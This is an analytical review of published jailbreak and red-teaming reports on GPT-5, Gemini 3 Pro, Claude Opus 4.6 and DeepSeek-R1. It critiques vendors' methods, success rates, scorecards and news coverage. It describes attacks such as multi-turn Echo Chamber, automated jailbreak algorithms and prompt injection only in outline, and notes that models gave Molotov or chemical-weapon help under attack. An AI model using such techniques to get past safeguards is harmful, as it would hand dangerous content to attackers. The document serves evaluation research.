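Some coverage went further and treated the GPT-5 jailbreak as evidence that the new model was worse than its predecessors. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* combined NeuralTrust's result with SPLX's scores and concluded that GPT-5's exploitable weaknesses had grown along with its capabilities. NeuralTrust's post doesn't support that comparison, because it reports no test of an earlier OpenAI model. The same approach also worked on Grok-4 and Gemini, according to Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours*, so the weakness wasn't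 unique to GPT-5.

Results from Alobaid and colleagues show how misleading this kind of inference can be. In their manual tests, they got Molotov instructions from four of five models, but not from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Someone who compared that failure with Jordà's success with gpt-5-chat might conclude that OpenAI's models had become less safe.

But Alobaid and colleagues also ran an automated version of Echo Chamber on 12 other harmful tasks, and those results point the other way:

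| Model | Echo Chamber success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16.7% |

The percentages correspond to 12 successes in 23 tests for the two older models and 4 in 23 for the two newer ones. These results show that an assessment of a model's safety can depend on whether the tester looks at one goal or a dozen. They don't settle how safe gpt-5-chat was, because the researchers didn't include it, and GPT-5 mini and nano are smaller models.

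Running the same test on the old and new models gives better evidence of change. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade in 35% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of the requests. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates near zero on the same kind of topic. These results give some evidence of how models rank and how they change between versions, but only for persuasion.

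### Why testers ask for a Molotov cocktail

In three of the five reports, one goal is to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, which SecurityWeek calls "a common test to prove a jailbreak". The test is convenient because models usually refuse the plain request and a tester can recognise a correct answer without special knowledge. The information is also widely available, so revealing some of it does little harm.

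For the same reason, a success is better evidence about the model's safeguards than about danger to the public. Someone who gets the instructions from GPT-5 has learned little that they couldn't have found elsewhere. Tenable overstates the danger in its opening sentence by saying that GPT-5 explained how to build "an explosive". A Molotov cocktail is an incendiary device, the term Alobaid and colleagues use.

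Neither GPT-5 report describes asking the model for the instructions outright, to check that it would refuse. NeuralTrust's earlier post *Echo Chamber* (2025) includes this baseline, showing a model that refuses the plain request and then complies under attack. The baseline would have been especially useful for GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to give whatever part of an answer it safely could. If asked outright, GPT-5 would presumably give some history of the Molotov cocktail but almost certainly not a full set of instructions, so both attacks probably did succeed.

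It is less clear how a model that gives Molotov cocktail instructions will respond to other requests. When Alobaid and colleagues ran their automated attack on seven models, it always obtained a design for an assassination weapon but never a computer virus. NeuralTrust's earlier post gives success rates above 90% for hate speech and violence, but only above 40% for illegal activities. (The post's count of attempts is inconsistent. It reports 200 per model, but eight categories with two versions of the attack and ten attempts each come to 160.) In the Grok-4 test, too, the attack succeeded less often for the toxin than for the Molotov cocktail. So a model that explains how to make a Molotov cocktail may still refuse much more dangerous requests, and a tester has to try those requests to find out.

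### Grave claims with the evidence withheld

AIM tried much more dangerous requests. If Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 gave complete and accurate instructions for making smallpox or sarin, that would matter far more than anything in the Molotov reports. But a jailbroken model can also be confidently wrong, and it would take a virologist to tell whether the smallpox instructions were accurate. AIM's team described Gemini's steps as "viable", according to Android Authority, which doesn't mention any outside expert. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* notes that the severity is impossible to gauge without the prompts or the test set-up.

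In its press release on Claude Opus 4.6, AIM also claims to have found a "near-universal jailbreak vector". A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to comply with a class of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, rather than a single bad answer. AIM would need to report successes across many requests to show that it had found one.

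AIM's press release also says that Claude's refusal rate for questions about AI safety research had dropped from about 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6, and that this drop caused the vulnerability. AIM could have tested this explanation by running the same attack on the previous Opus model, but it reports no such comparison.

Anthropic's own tests make part of the claim more believable. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in some settings where the model operates a computer, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to misuse and knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons in small ways. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reported that the model did this in one pilot test. Anthropic found that some of this misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only conversations, and AIM doesn't say which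 setting it used.

Opus 4.6 also gave harmless responses more than 99% of the time in a set of difficult tests, a figure NeuralTrust relayed in a post about the model. This is consistent with AIM's report, because a determined attacker needs only one of the remaining cases. So AIM quite plausibly got Claude to say something about chemical weapons that it shouldn't have. But there is no public evidence on whether Claude gave usable instructions for making smallpox.

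AIM Intelligence could reply that withholding the details was responsible. If the prompts worked, publishing them would let other people use them, and if the outputs were accurate, publishing them would spread the instructions directly. The company has published attack methods before, so its silence about smallpox may well have been deliberate caution. It announced that two of its papers, including one on compressing multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, had been accepted for the main 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

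Caution is a good reason to keep the prompts and outputs secret, but AIM could have published the number of goals and attempts, the model's settings, and whether a qualified person checked the answers. None of this would help an attacker much.

AIM could also have shared the rest privately. With the prompts and full transcripts, Google and Anthropic could have repeated the attacks and confirmed or disputed the results. An independent expert in biological weapons could have read the outputs in confidence and published a short verdict on whether they were accurate. Channels for this kind of disclosure exist:

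- Anthropic lists a bug bounty program, which rewards people who report weaknesses, among its protections against chemical and biological misuse.
- CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has published a note on a jailbreak that affected products from eight AI developers.

AIM may have contacted the developers without announcing it. If it did, a sentence saying so would have made its claims easier to trust. Alobaid and colleagues say in their paper that they notified the providers of the affected models before publication. They also put full transcripts of their manual attacks online, which is easier to justify when the transcripts are about Molotov cocktails than when they are about smallpox.

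### Time since release and time spent attacking

Headlines about these reports often confuse how long the model had been available when someone broke it with how long the attackers worked on it.

NeuralTrust's 48 hours and Tenable's 24 are times since a model's release. Unless the testers had early access, they can't have worked on the model for longer than that, but they may have spent 20 minutes on it or the whole period. Security Boulevard's headline blurred this difference by saying that it "took a day" to jailbreak GPT-5.

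On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, Android Authority reported AIM's five-minute attack on the model under a headline containing the words "jailbroken in minutes". A reader could easily think the model was jailbroken minutes after its launch.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the confusion comes from AIM's own press release, which says that the team bypassed the safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". Literally, this means the jailbreak happened within half an hour of the launch. Intelligibberish took it to mean that the researchers needed half an hour once they had started, which seems more likely.

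A company can use the time since release to estimate how soon after a launch to expect working attacks. The time spent attacking comes closer to measuring how well a model resists, but only if the tester counts all of the work. Lumenova AI (2025) reported that it had jailbroken GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in under an hour, but that perfecting the initial prompt took much longer than the jailbreak. AIM's figures may leave out similar work.

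The time an attack took is easier to interpret when the testers also say what they were trying to achieve. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 in a six-hour test, according to *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*. Finding a technique that works across a whole class of requests is much harder than getting one bad answer. To compare the six hours with AIM's 30 minutes, we would also need to know how many people worked on each test, what they had prepared, and whether AIM's team stopped at its first success.

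## The 100% result for DeepSeek-R1

Cisco's 100% result for DeepSeek-R1 comes from a test of 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought in 2024, reported that R1 failed to block any of them. They also tested five other models, and their results show that R1 was easy to jailbreak but so was at least one well-known American model, which readers who see only the 100% won't learn.

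### How Cisco ran the test

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and ran what they call an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. Software checked the responses for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. As is usual, their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that were jailbroken, not the share of attempts that worked.

A rate of 100% therefore means that the algorithm eventually found a version of every request that R1 answered. R1 could have refused several versions first, although SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* described the result as if every attempt had worked. HarmBench supplies plain harmful requests, which the algorithm had to turn into attacks, so Fortune (2025) was wrong to report that the researchers used 50 common jailbreak prompts.

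Singer and colleagues put the other models' rates in a chart, and some news outlets copied them incorrectly. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26%, the same as o1-preview. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* lists it at 36%. The higher figure fits SecurityWeek's account, in which o1 scored 26% and the other four comparison models scored between 36% and 96%.

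TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports a rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. The figure is almost certainly for GPT-4o, because HackSignal reports 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a reader who commented under Cisco's post also gave 86% for ChatGPT. TechRadar's article and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* both report 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

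The table lists the reconstructed rates and the number of requests each model must have blocked. The last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Model | ASR | Requests blocked, out of 50 | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 0 | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 2 | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 7 | 73.3–94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 18 | 49.2–77.1% |
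| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 32 | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 37 | 14.6–40.3% |

### What the researchers left out

The post omits most of what another team would need to repeat the test:

- the algorithm, which the researchers describe only as more capable than Tree of Attacks with Pruning, their earlier automated method;
- the attempt budget for each request;
- the 50 requests and the transcripts of the responses;
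- how many responses people checked, and how often they disagreed with the software;
- where the researchers ran R1, and whether any of the models had a system prompt or outside filters;
- how many of the requests each model would have answered without an attack.

Commenters on the post asked for the procedure, some harmless examples and the size of the R1 model tested. The researchers promised a follow-up post on how the algorithm jailbreaks reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

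The total cost of less than $50 suggests a rough limit on the number of attempts. *DeepSh\*t* (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025), a report from the security firm HiddenLayer, lists OpenAI's price for o1 in late January 2025 as $60 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. If the $50 covered all six models, then even spending all of it on o1 would have bought only about 17,000 tokens for each of the 50 requests. A reasoning model can easily use more than a thousand tokens on one answer, so the researchers probably tried each request on o1 no more than a dozen or so times.

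R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens, about 27 times less, so the same money would have bought far more attempts to attack R1. The researchers may well have given every model the same number of attempts, but they don't say so, and more attempts would have raised R1's attack success rate.

Cisco's result also lacks a baseline for how often R1 answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company's own paper on the model, gives R1 without filters a safety score of 35 out of 100 on HarmBench, apparently for plain requests. The paper's safety section uses data from April 2025, so it came after Cisco's test. If the score is right, R1 would have answered roughly 65% of HarmBench's requests without any jailbreak, and Cisco's algorithm could account only for the rest.

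Some of those answers did little harm. DeepSeek-AI found that R1 did especially badly on requests about intellectual property, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". A model fails the test if it prints the lyrics, just as it would if it explained how to attack a computer network. Singer and colleagues say their 50 requests covered six of HarmBench's seven categories of harm, but they don't name the missing one. If copyright was among the six, R1 may have failed some of the 50 requests by printing song lyrics.

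The researchers also define a failure loosely, as an "affirmative answer", and don't say whether they counted vague or wrong answers as jailbreaks.

### How much 50 out of 50 can prove

If the algorithm's true success rate against R1 is r, its chance of succeeding on 50 requests in a row is r^50. For r = 0.929, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% range. So the result is compatible with a true rate from about 93% to 100%. R1 could block up to 26 of HarmBench's 400 requests and still have at least a 2.5% chance of blocking none of the 50 that the researchers drew.

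The sample is large enough to show that this attack almost always worked on R1, but it's less useful for ranking R1 against the models with the closest results.

Suppose that R1 and Llama faced the same 50 requests, as Singer and colleagues imply but don't state. The algorithm succeeded against both models on 48 of them, and those requests don't help to tell the models apart. On the remaining two, Llama blocked the attack and R1 didn't. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all d disagreements favour the same model is:

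p = 2 × (1/2)^d

For Llama, d = 2 and p = 0.5. Two equally vulnerable models would produce a result this lopsided half the time, so Cisco's test provides almost no evidence that R1 is weaker than Llama. For GPT-4o, d = 7 and p is about 0.016, which is fairly good evidence of a difference. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, p is below 0.0001. If each model instead faced its own random sample of requests, the appropriate test gives almost the same p-values, about 0.5 for Llama and 0.012 for GPT-4o.

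Singer and colleagues write that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". The contrast is stark with o1-preview and Claude, but not with Llama. CX Today described the chart more accurately, reporting that R1 did not perform considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o but trailed the other models by some distance. The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, but it might not matter much to somebody worried about a determined attacker, because either model would answer most of the attacker's requests.

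The researchers could have settled the comparison with Llama by running all 400 requests, which would have cost less than $400 if the cost rises in proportion to the number of requests. If Llama had again blocked 4% of them and R1 none, the two models would have differed on 16 requests, and p would have been about 0.00003.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make a model safer

Singer and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which they call "the most conservative setting". Temperature only controls randomness, and at zero the model picks the most likely next word at every step, whether that word leads towards a refusal or harmful help. The 100% result therefore doesn't show that R1 failed every time even at its safest setting.

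At an ordinary temperature, the model that must never reveal the murderer in a detective novel might refuse a certain question 60% of the time and name the murderer the other 40%. At temperature 0 it will, roughly speaking, refuse that question every time. If another question gets the murderer's name 60% of the time at the ordinary temperature, the model will name the murderer every time at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can therefore make a model look safer or less safe, depending on what it tends to do with each question.

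The researchers said they used temperature 0 for reproducibility, which is a good reason. At that setting, a model should give much the same response each time it gets the same prompt. But outsiders can't take advantage of this because they don't have the prompts.

The setting may also have been a poor choice for R1 in particular. DeepSeek-AI found that always picking the most likely word made long-reasoning models repeat themselves more and made their results vary widely between versions of the model, so it used a temperature of 0.6 to evaluate R1's abilities. Nobody knows whether Cisco's ASR, which was already at the maximum of 100%, would have been lower at 0.6.

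### Whether cheap training weakened R1

Singer and colleagues go beyond measuring R1's weakness and suggest a cause. They write that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and they name three:

- reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results;
- chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own written reasoning;
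- distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

Testing this explanation would require an ablation, which means training the same model with and without each method and then attacking both versions. Cisco didn't run one, and a security firm couldn't reasonably be expected to train a large model several times. But without an ablation the explanation is only a guess, and Cisco's own results don't fit it well. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest ASR of the six. Llama and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models, had the ASRs closest to R1's.

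Distillation is an especially unlikely cause. As Singer and colleagues explain, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from a large one, and that can't have harmed the large one. Distillation could have affected R1 only if DeepSeek had also trained R1 on another model's output. Martin and colleagues suspected this because R1 sometimes claimed that OpenAI had made it.

DeepSeek's own tests come closer to an ablation. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length, started from the same base model and then went through different training. DeepSeek-AI asked both models and several competitors 1,120 risky questions, then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232 and added to the questions. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the table gives the share it marked as unsafe.

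| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Jailbreaks doubled V3's rate of unsafe answers and more than tripled R1's. Something in how DeepSeek turned the base model into R1 seems to have made it much easier to jailbreak, so Singer and colleagues may have been partly right.

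These figures still don't show that reinforcement learning or reasoning damaged R1's safety training. R1 also displays its reasoning, which gives a judge more text in which to find something unsafe. When DeepSeek-AI hid the reasoning, R1's HarmBench score without the filter rose from 35 to 58, against 67 for V3. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 32 points to 9. DeepSeek may also have put less effort into safety than its competitors did, as one reader suggested under Cisco's post. But it did train a separate model on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, and it used that model's safety scores as a reward when training R1.

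DeepSeek's test also suggests that Cisco's may understate the difference between R1 and GPT-4o. Ready-made jailbreaks got unsafe answers from R1 almost three times as often as from GPT-4o, whereas Cisco's ASRs for the two were 100% and 86%. Cisco's algorithm presumably kept adapting each request until something worked. An attack that strong breaks most weak models, so their scores are all close to 100% even if one is much easier to break than another.

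### Open weights and hosted models

The filter is a more serious problem for Cisco's comparison. R1 and Llama 3.1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them without filters. GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and o1 are available only as hosted services, whose operators can add filters. The two open-weight models had the two highest ASRs. Six models are too few to show that filters explain the difference, but that explanation fits the results better than cheap training does.

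DeepSeek's hosted service also has a filter. Software first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, V3 reviews the exchange against a set of safety rules, and the service can then retract it. In DeepSeek's test, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, below the 12.1% for o1. DeepSeek has an interest in that result, and the filtered service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright. Even so, R1 looks much worse than o1 without the filter and somewhat better with it.

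Singer and colleagues don't say which version they attacked, but a 100% attack success rate would be surprising with the filter on. They credit o1's "model guardrails" with blocking most attacks, but don't separate the attacks the model refused from those OpenAI's filters caught.

For some companies, the result without a filter is the relevant one. If the bookshop from the earlier examples downloaded R1 and ran it on its own server, its only protection would be R1's training. Cisco recommends third-party guardrails in this situation, and it sells them. But DeepSeek-AI, which doesn't profit from those sales, similarly recommends that developers who deploy R1 add a filter like its own.

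### Other vendors' reports on R1

At least seven other security firms published findings about R1 within about three weeks of its release. Three of them mostly showed examples:

- KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) has screenshots of R1 giving harmful answers to jailbreaks from early 2023, including one that no longer worked in its original form on GPT-4.
- Martin and colleagues at HiddenLayer were surprised to find that other old jailbreaks still worked, and listed the kinds of attack that succeeded.
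- Adversa AI got bomb-making instructions, among other things, from DeepSeek's chatbot, as Gizmodo reported.

KELA's report also warns against taking such output at face value. R1 produced a table of private details about senior OpenAI employees. KELA presents this as a breach of privacy, but then notes that the details appear to be false, because DeepSeek has no access to OpenAI's internal data.

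*Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. The team tried three multi-turn techniques and claims "high bypass/jailbreak rates", but gives no figures. It was more careful than most about what counts as a success. It first showed the model refusing a plain request, and when an early answer about malware was too general to use, it kept asking until it got working detail.

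The other three firms published percentages. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports that 58% of 885 attacks, covering 18 types, succeeded. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives separate rates for five kinds of harm, and AppSOC's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* gives rates for six kinds of failure. The table compares their designs with Cisco's.

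| Publisher | Date in 2025 | Model tested | Number of tests | Main result | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | 27 January | DeepSeek's chatbot | Not given | Examples only | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in single examples |
| HiddenLayer | 30 January | R1, set-up not given | Not given | Examples only | None |
| Cisco | 31 January | R1, set-up not given | 50 requests | 100% | Five |
| Enkrypt AI | 31 January | R1, set-up not given | Not given | 45% for harmful content | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
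| Qualys | 31 January | Small model distilled from R1 | 885 jailbreak attacks | 58% | None |
| Palo Alto Networks | By 31 January | Large model distilled from R1 | Seven scenarios | "High", no figure | None |
| AppSOC | 11 February | "A version" of R1 | 6,400 across all categories | 91% for jailbreaks | None |

### Why the rates differ

The jailbreak rates in these reports run from 45% to 100%, partly because the firms tested different models. Bachwani introduces the Qualys study as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model", but the team attacked a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while R1 has 671 billion. The small model's weaknesses may come from Llama, from R1 or from the extra training, and the study didn't test an ordinary Llama model, which could have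 helped to identify the source. The result is useful to people who run the small model on their own computers, but it doesn't measure R1.

Unit 42 also tested a distilled model, and wrote that it had "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently". But DeepSeek's hosted chatbot has a filter, which could change its responses. The filter didn't block everything, since KELA got harmful answers from the chatbot, but results from a downloaded model still may not apply to the hosted one.

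The firms also counted different things. Cisco counted requests for which at least one attack worked, whereas Bachwani counted individual attacks. The 885 attacks come to about 49 for each of the 18 types. If the team tried all 18 types on the same 49 or so requests, a 58% success rate would mean that about ten types worked on the average request. Almost every request would then probably have succeeded at least once, so Cisco's method might give a figure close to 100%. Bachwani doesn't say how the team combined attacks and requests, so nobody can convert one figure into the other.

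Qualys ran a second test of 891 questions without jailbreaks, and the model failed 61% of them, slightly more than the 58% with jailbreaks. The second test also covers problems such as factual errors and unauthorised legal advice, which a model can produce without an attacker's help, so the higher failure rate doesn't mean that jailbreaks made the model safer.

Enkrypt AI has the most detailed breakdown, but its headline comparisons are selective. It announced that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. R1's rate was 45%, so o1's must have been about 4%. In the same report, R1's rate was 2.5 times GPT-4o's, which implies about 18% for GPT-4o. Both ratios correctly describe the same test, but the first sounds far more dramatic because o1's rate was so low.

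For each of the four kinds of harm it covers, the report's summary compares R1 with whichever competitor gives the largest stated ratio. For insecure code, that competitor is o1, although R1 was only 1.25 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. For bias, it is Claude 3 Opus, with a ratio of three. According to the full text, R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, so its 83% failure rate on the bias tests is weak evidence of a problem particular to R1.

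Enkrypt AI's ratings and examples also suggest a low bar for failure. It rates R1's risk as "HIGH" for both bias, where 83% of attacks succeeded, and toxicity, where 6.68% did. Its category for weapons of mass destruction, where 13% of attacks succeeded, includes cybersecurity. The example for that category explains the biochemistry of how a chemical weapon damages the body, but not how to make or use one. Its example of harmful content is an article on terrorist recruitment, framed as a guide to countering such recruitment. Firms normally choose their most convincing examples for a report, so some of the other responses Enkrypt counted as failures may have been milder still.

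AppSOC's blog gives a 93% failure rate for malware, but PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Security Testers Uncover ‘Pandora’s Box’ of Cyberthreats* reports 98.8% for malware and 86.7% for virus code. Those two rates average 92.75%, so AppSOC may have combined them on its blog. ITPro Today reported AppSOC failure rates as low as 19.2%, but the lowest on the blog is 68%, so AppSOC must have left out R1's best results there or averaged them with worse ones. Elsewhere, AppSOC cautions that its results don't necessarily apply to other versions of R1, but it still advises companies not to use any of them.

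AppSOC also tested R1 with the filters of Microsoft's Azure cloud service off and then on, according to Information Security Buzz. The filters reduced failures on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips the model instructions that override its own, from 57.1% to 40%. (AppSOC's blog had given 86% for prompt injection, so one firm's figure for the same weakness can change a lot between tests.) The filters barely reduced malware failures, from 96.7% to 93.8%. DeepSeek reported a far larger effect from its own filter, so a company that runs R1 behind a filter would have to test its own set-up rather than assume it has the protection DeepSeek measured.

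## Vendor scorecards: SPLX's test of GPT-5

Most of the firms that attacked DeepSeek-R1 didn't say whether the model had a system prompt. For its report on GPT-5, SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios three times: with no system prompt, with a basic one containing short safety instructions, and with one that its Prompt Hardening tool had strengthened. The scores are harder to interpret than they look, and some contradict SPLX's own conclusions.

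### How SPLX tested and scored GPT-5

SPLX scored each set-up from 0 to 100 in four categories. Security covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, while safety covers harmful content and misuse. Business alignment measures whether a company's assistant sticks to its job. Trustworthiness covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), spam and manipulation.

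SPLX generated the attacks with Probe, a product it also sells. Probe consists of many "probes", each an automated test for one weakness. According to SPLX's July 2025 manual, a language model writes the attacks from set instructions and adapts them to the target's industry and company. Software then decides whether the target passed. The manual now carries the name of Zscaler, a larger security company. It states that "identical attacks are not guaranteed" when a customer repeats a test, so two models may face somewhat different attacks.

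SPLX weights its scores by risk, so a score isn't the percentage of attacks that the model resisted. According to SPLX's *Model Benchmarks*, each probe has a "risk priority". A failure in a high-priority probe loses the model more points, and that probe also counts for more in its category's score. SPLX set the priorities for a public chatbot that doesn't look up documents, but it doesn't publish the weights.

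Weights like these can change a score a lot. Suppose a bookshop tests its assistant with 50 attempts to make it name the murderer in a novel and 50 attempts to make it swear. The assistant names every murderer but never swears, so it resists half of the attacks. It scores 25 if the shop gives naming murderers three times the weight of swearing, and 75 if the shop reverses the weights. Without knowing the weights, nobody can convert GPT-5's scores into a number of successful attacks, although Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* turned an overall score of 11 into an "89% jailbreak success rate".

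### What the scores show

SPLX also ran the test on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The table combines the two sets of scores that SPLX published.

| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | Not given | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 |
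| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | Not given | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | Not given | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | Not given | 98.82 |

When the hardened prompt replaced the basic one, GPT-5's business alignment and security scores rose, but its safety score fell by more than five points and its overall score fell from 57 to 55. SPLX nonetheless writes that its hardened prompt brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", especially for business alignment and security.

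The overall drop may be due to chance. If the scores were ordinary pass rates on 1,000 tests, each would have a margin of error of about three points. Even if it is, a score that stayed about the same is poor evidence that the hardened prompt helped. In SPLX's *Probe Overview*, which explains customers' results, a score between 30 and 59.9 means "HIGH" risk, so GPT-5's 55 would fall in that band. The page is undated and the July 2025 manual has no such bands, so SPLX may have introduced them after the report.

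It is also unclear how SPLX calculated the overall scores. The plain average of GPT-5's four category scores rises from about 61 with the basic prompt to about 69 with the hardened one, while SPLX's overall score falls from 57 to 55. Safety is the only category that got worse, and it would need at least 70% of the weight for a weighted average to produce SPLX's overall scores. Such weights would fit GPT-4o's scores only if its unpublished trustworthiness score with the basic prompt was about 10 or lower. GPT-5 scored 100 for trustworthiness with that prompt. More likely, SPLX combined the scores in some other way or made a mistake.

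GPT-4o's security scores have a different problem. They fall from 81.95 with no system prompt to 52.37 with a basic safety prompt, whereas in SPLX's other published comparisons, every model's security score rose with the basic prompt. The drop could be because a system prompt gives attackers something to steal. But less than four weeks earlier, SPLX's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025) reported a security score of only 33.78 for GPT-4o with no system prompt. That figure would fit GPT-4o's other two security scores much better, since the model would then improve with each stronger prompt.

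Either SPLX changed its test between the reports or the 81.95 is an error. GPT-5's raw security score of 2.26 looks poor next to either figure, but the gap is about 32 points with the lower figure, compared with 80 points with the 81.95.

### What "nearly unusable for enterprise" means

SPLX called the raw GPT-5 "nearly unusable for enterprise" partly because it scored 1.74 for business alignment, a category in which no raw model could reasonably be expected to do well.

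SPLX's *Business Alignment* describes four probes. One checks whether an assistant promotes competitors, and requires the tester to supply the company's name, its services and a list of its rivals. The others check whether the assistant goes off topic, lets users exploit it for unintended purposes, or makes unauthorized commitments, such as refunds. A model with no system prompt has not been told which company it represents or what topic to stick to. If a user asks it to recommend a bookshop, naming the best one is helpful, and counts as a failure only if the model is meant to represent a different bookshop.

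The scores fit this explanation. SPLX has published raw business alignment scores for six models. They range from 0 to 1.74, and GPT-5's is the highest.

Some of the security results raise a similar question. SPLX reported that raw Grok 4 "leaked restricted data" in its prompt injection tests, but didn't explain what restricted data the model had without a system prompt. The testers may have put some in the conversation. The safety score doesn't have this problem, because a model shouldn't explain how to build a bomb whoever it works for, so GPT-5's safety score of 13.57 is the strongest evidence against the raw model.

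A fair version of the verdict would be that a company shouldn't let the public use GPT-5 through the API without giving the model any instructions. That is good advice, but few companies would deploy the model that way on purpose. SPLX's Grok 4 report gives hobbyists' scripts and badly configured developer keys as typical examples of raw use.

Testing the raw model can still help customers who build on the API, because they start with the raw model and write the system prompt themselves. A very low raw score also means that most of their protection will have to come from that prompt. If somebody later shortens it to save money, or an attacker gets the model to ignore it, little protection may be left.

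The basic prompt matters more to most customers, and SPLX describes it in two incompatible ways. SPLX calls it "a minimal, generic safety instruction layer" in one part of the GPT-5 post and OpenAI's "basic prompt layer" or "internal prompt layer" in others, so CyberInsider told readers that SPLX had tested OpenAI's own system prompt.

SPLX probably wrote the prompt itself, as it did for its Grok 4 test, which used a prompt for a finance chatbot. *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), which SPLX published three days after the GPT-5 post, also uses a basic prompt modeled on what software companies in finance usually write. If SPLX used the same kind of prompt for GPT-5, the gaps it blames on "OpenAI's internal prompt layer" are partly gaps in its own prompt. SPLX also says that small changes in phrasing can make a model ten times better at resisting jailbreaks, so a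 score for one basic prompt is a weak guide to how GPT-5 would do with another.

### The same test on Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

SPLX published reports on four new models within a month. All four reports used the same three kinds of system prompt and roughly the same attacks. The table gives rounded scores for security, safety and business alignment, in that order, and SPLX's verdict on each model after hardening.

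| Model | Report in 2025 | No prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Verdict after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14 July | 0 / 0 / 0 | 91 / 99 / 86 | 94 / 100 / 98 | "fully enterprise-ready" |
| Kimi K2 | 17 July | 2 / 4 / 0 | 45 / 65 / 73 | 60 / 83 / 86 | "not yet ready for safe deployment" |
| GPT-5 | 8 August | 2 / 14 / 2 | 43 / 57 / 43 | 55 / 52 / 67 | "enterprise-grade safety levels" |
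| GLM-4.5 | 11 August | 2 / 5 / 0 | 54 / 99 / 96 | 95 / 100 / 100 | "suitable for enterprise deployment" |

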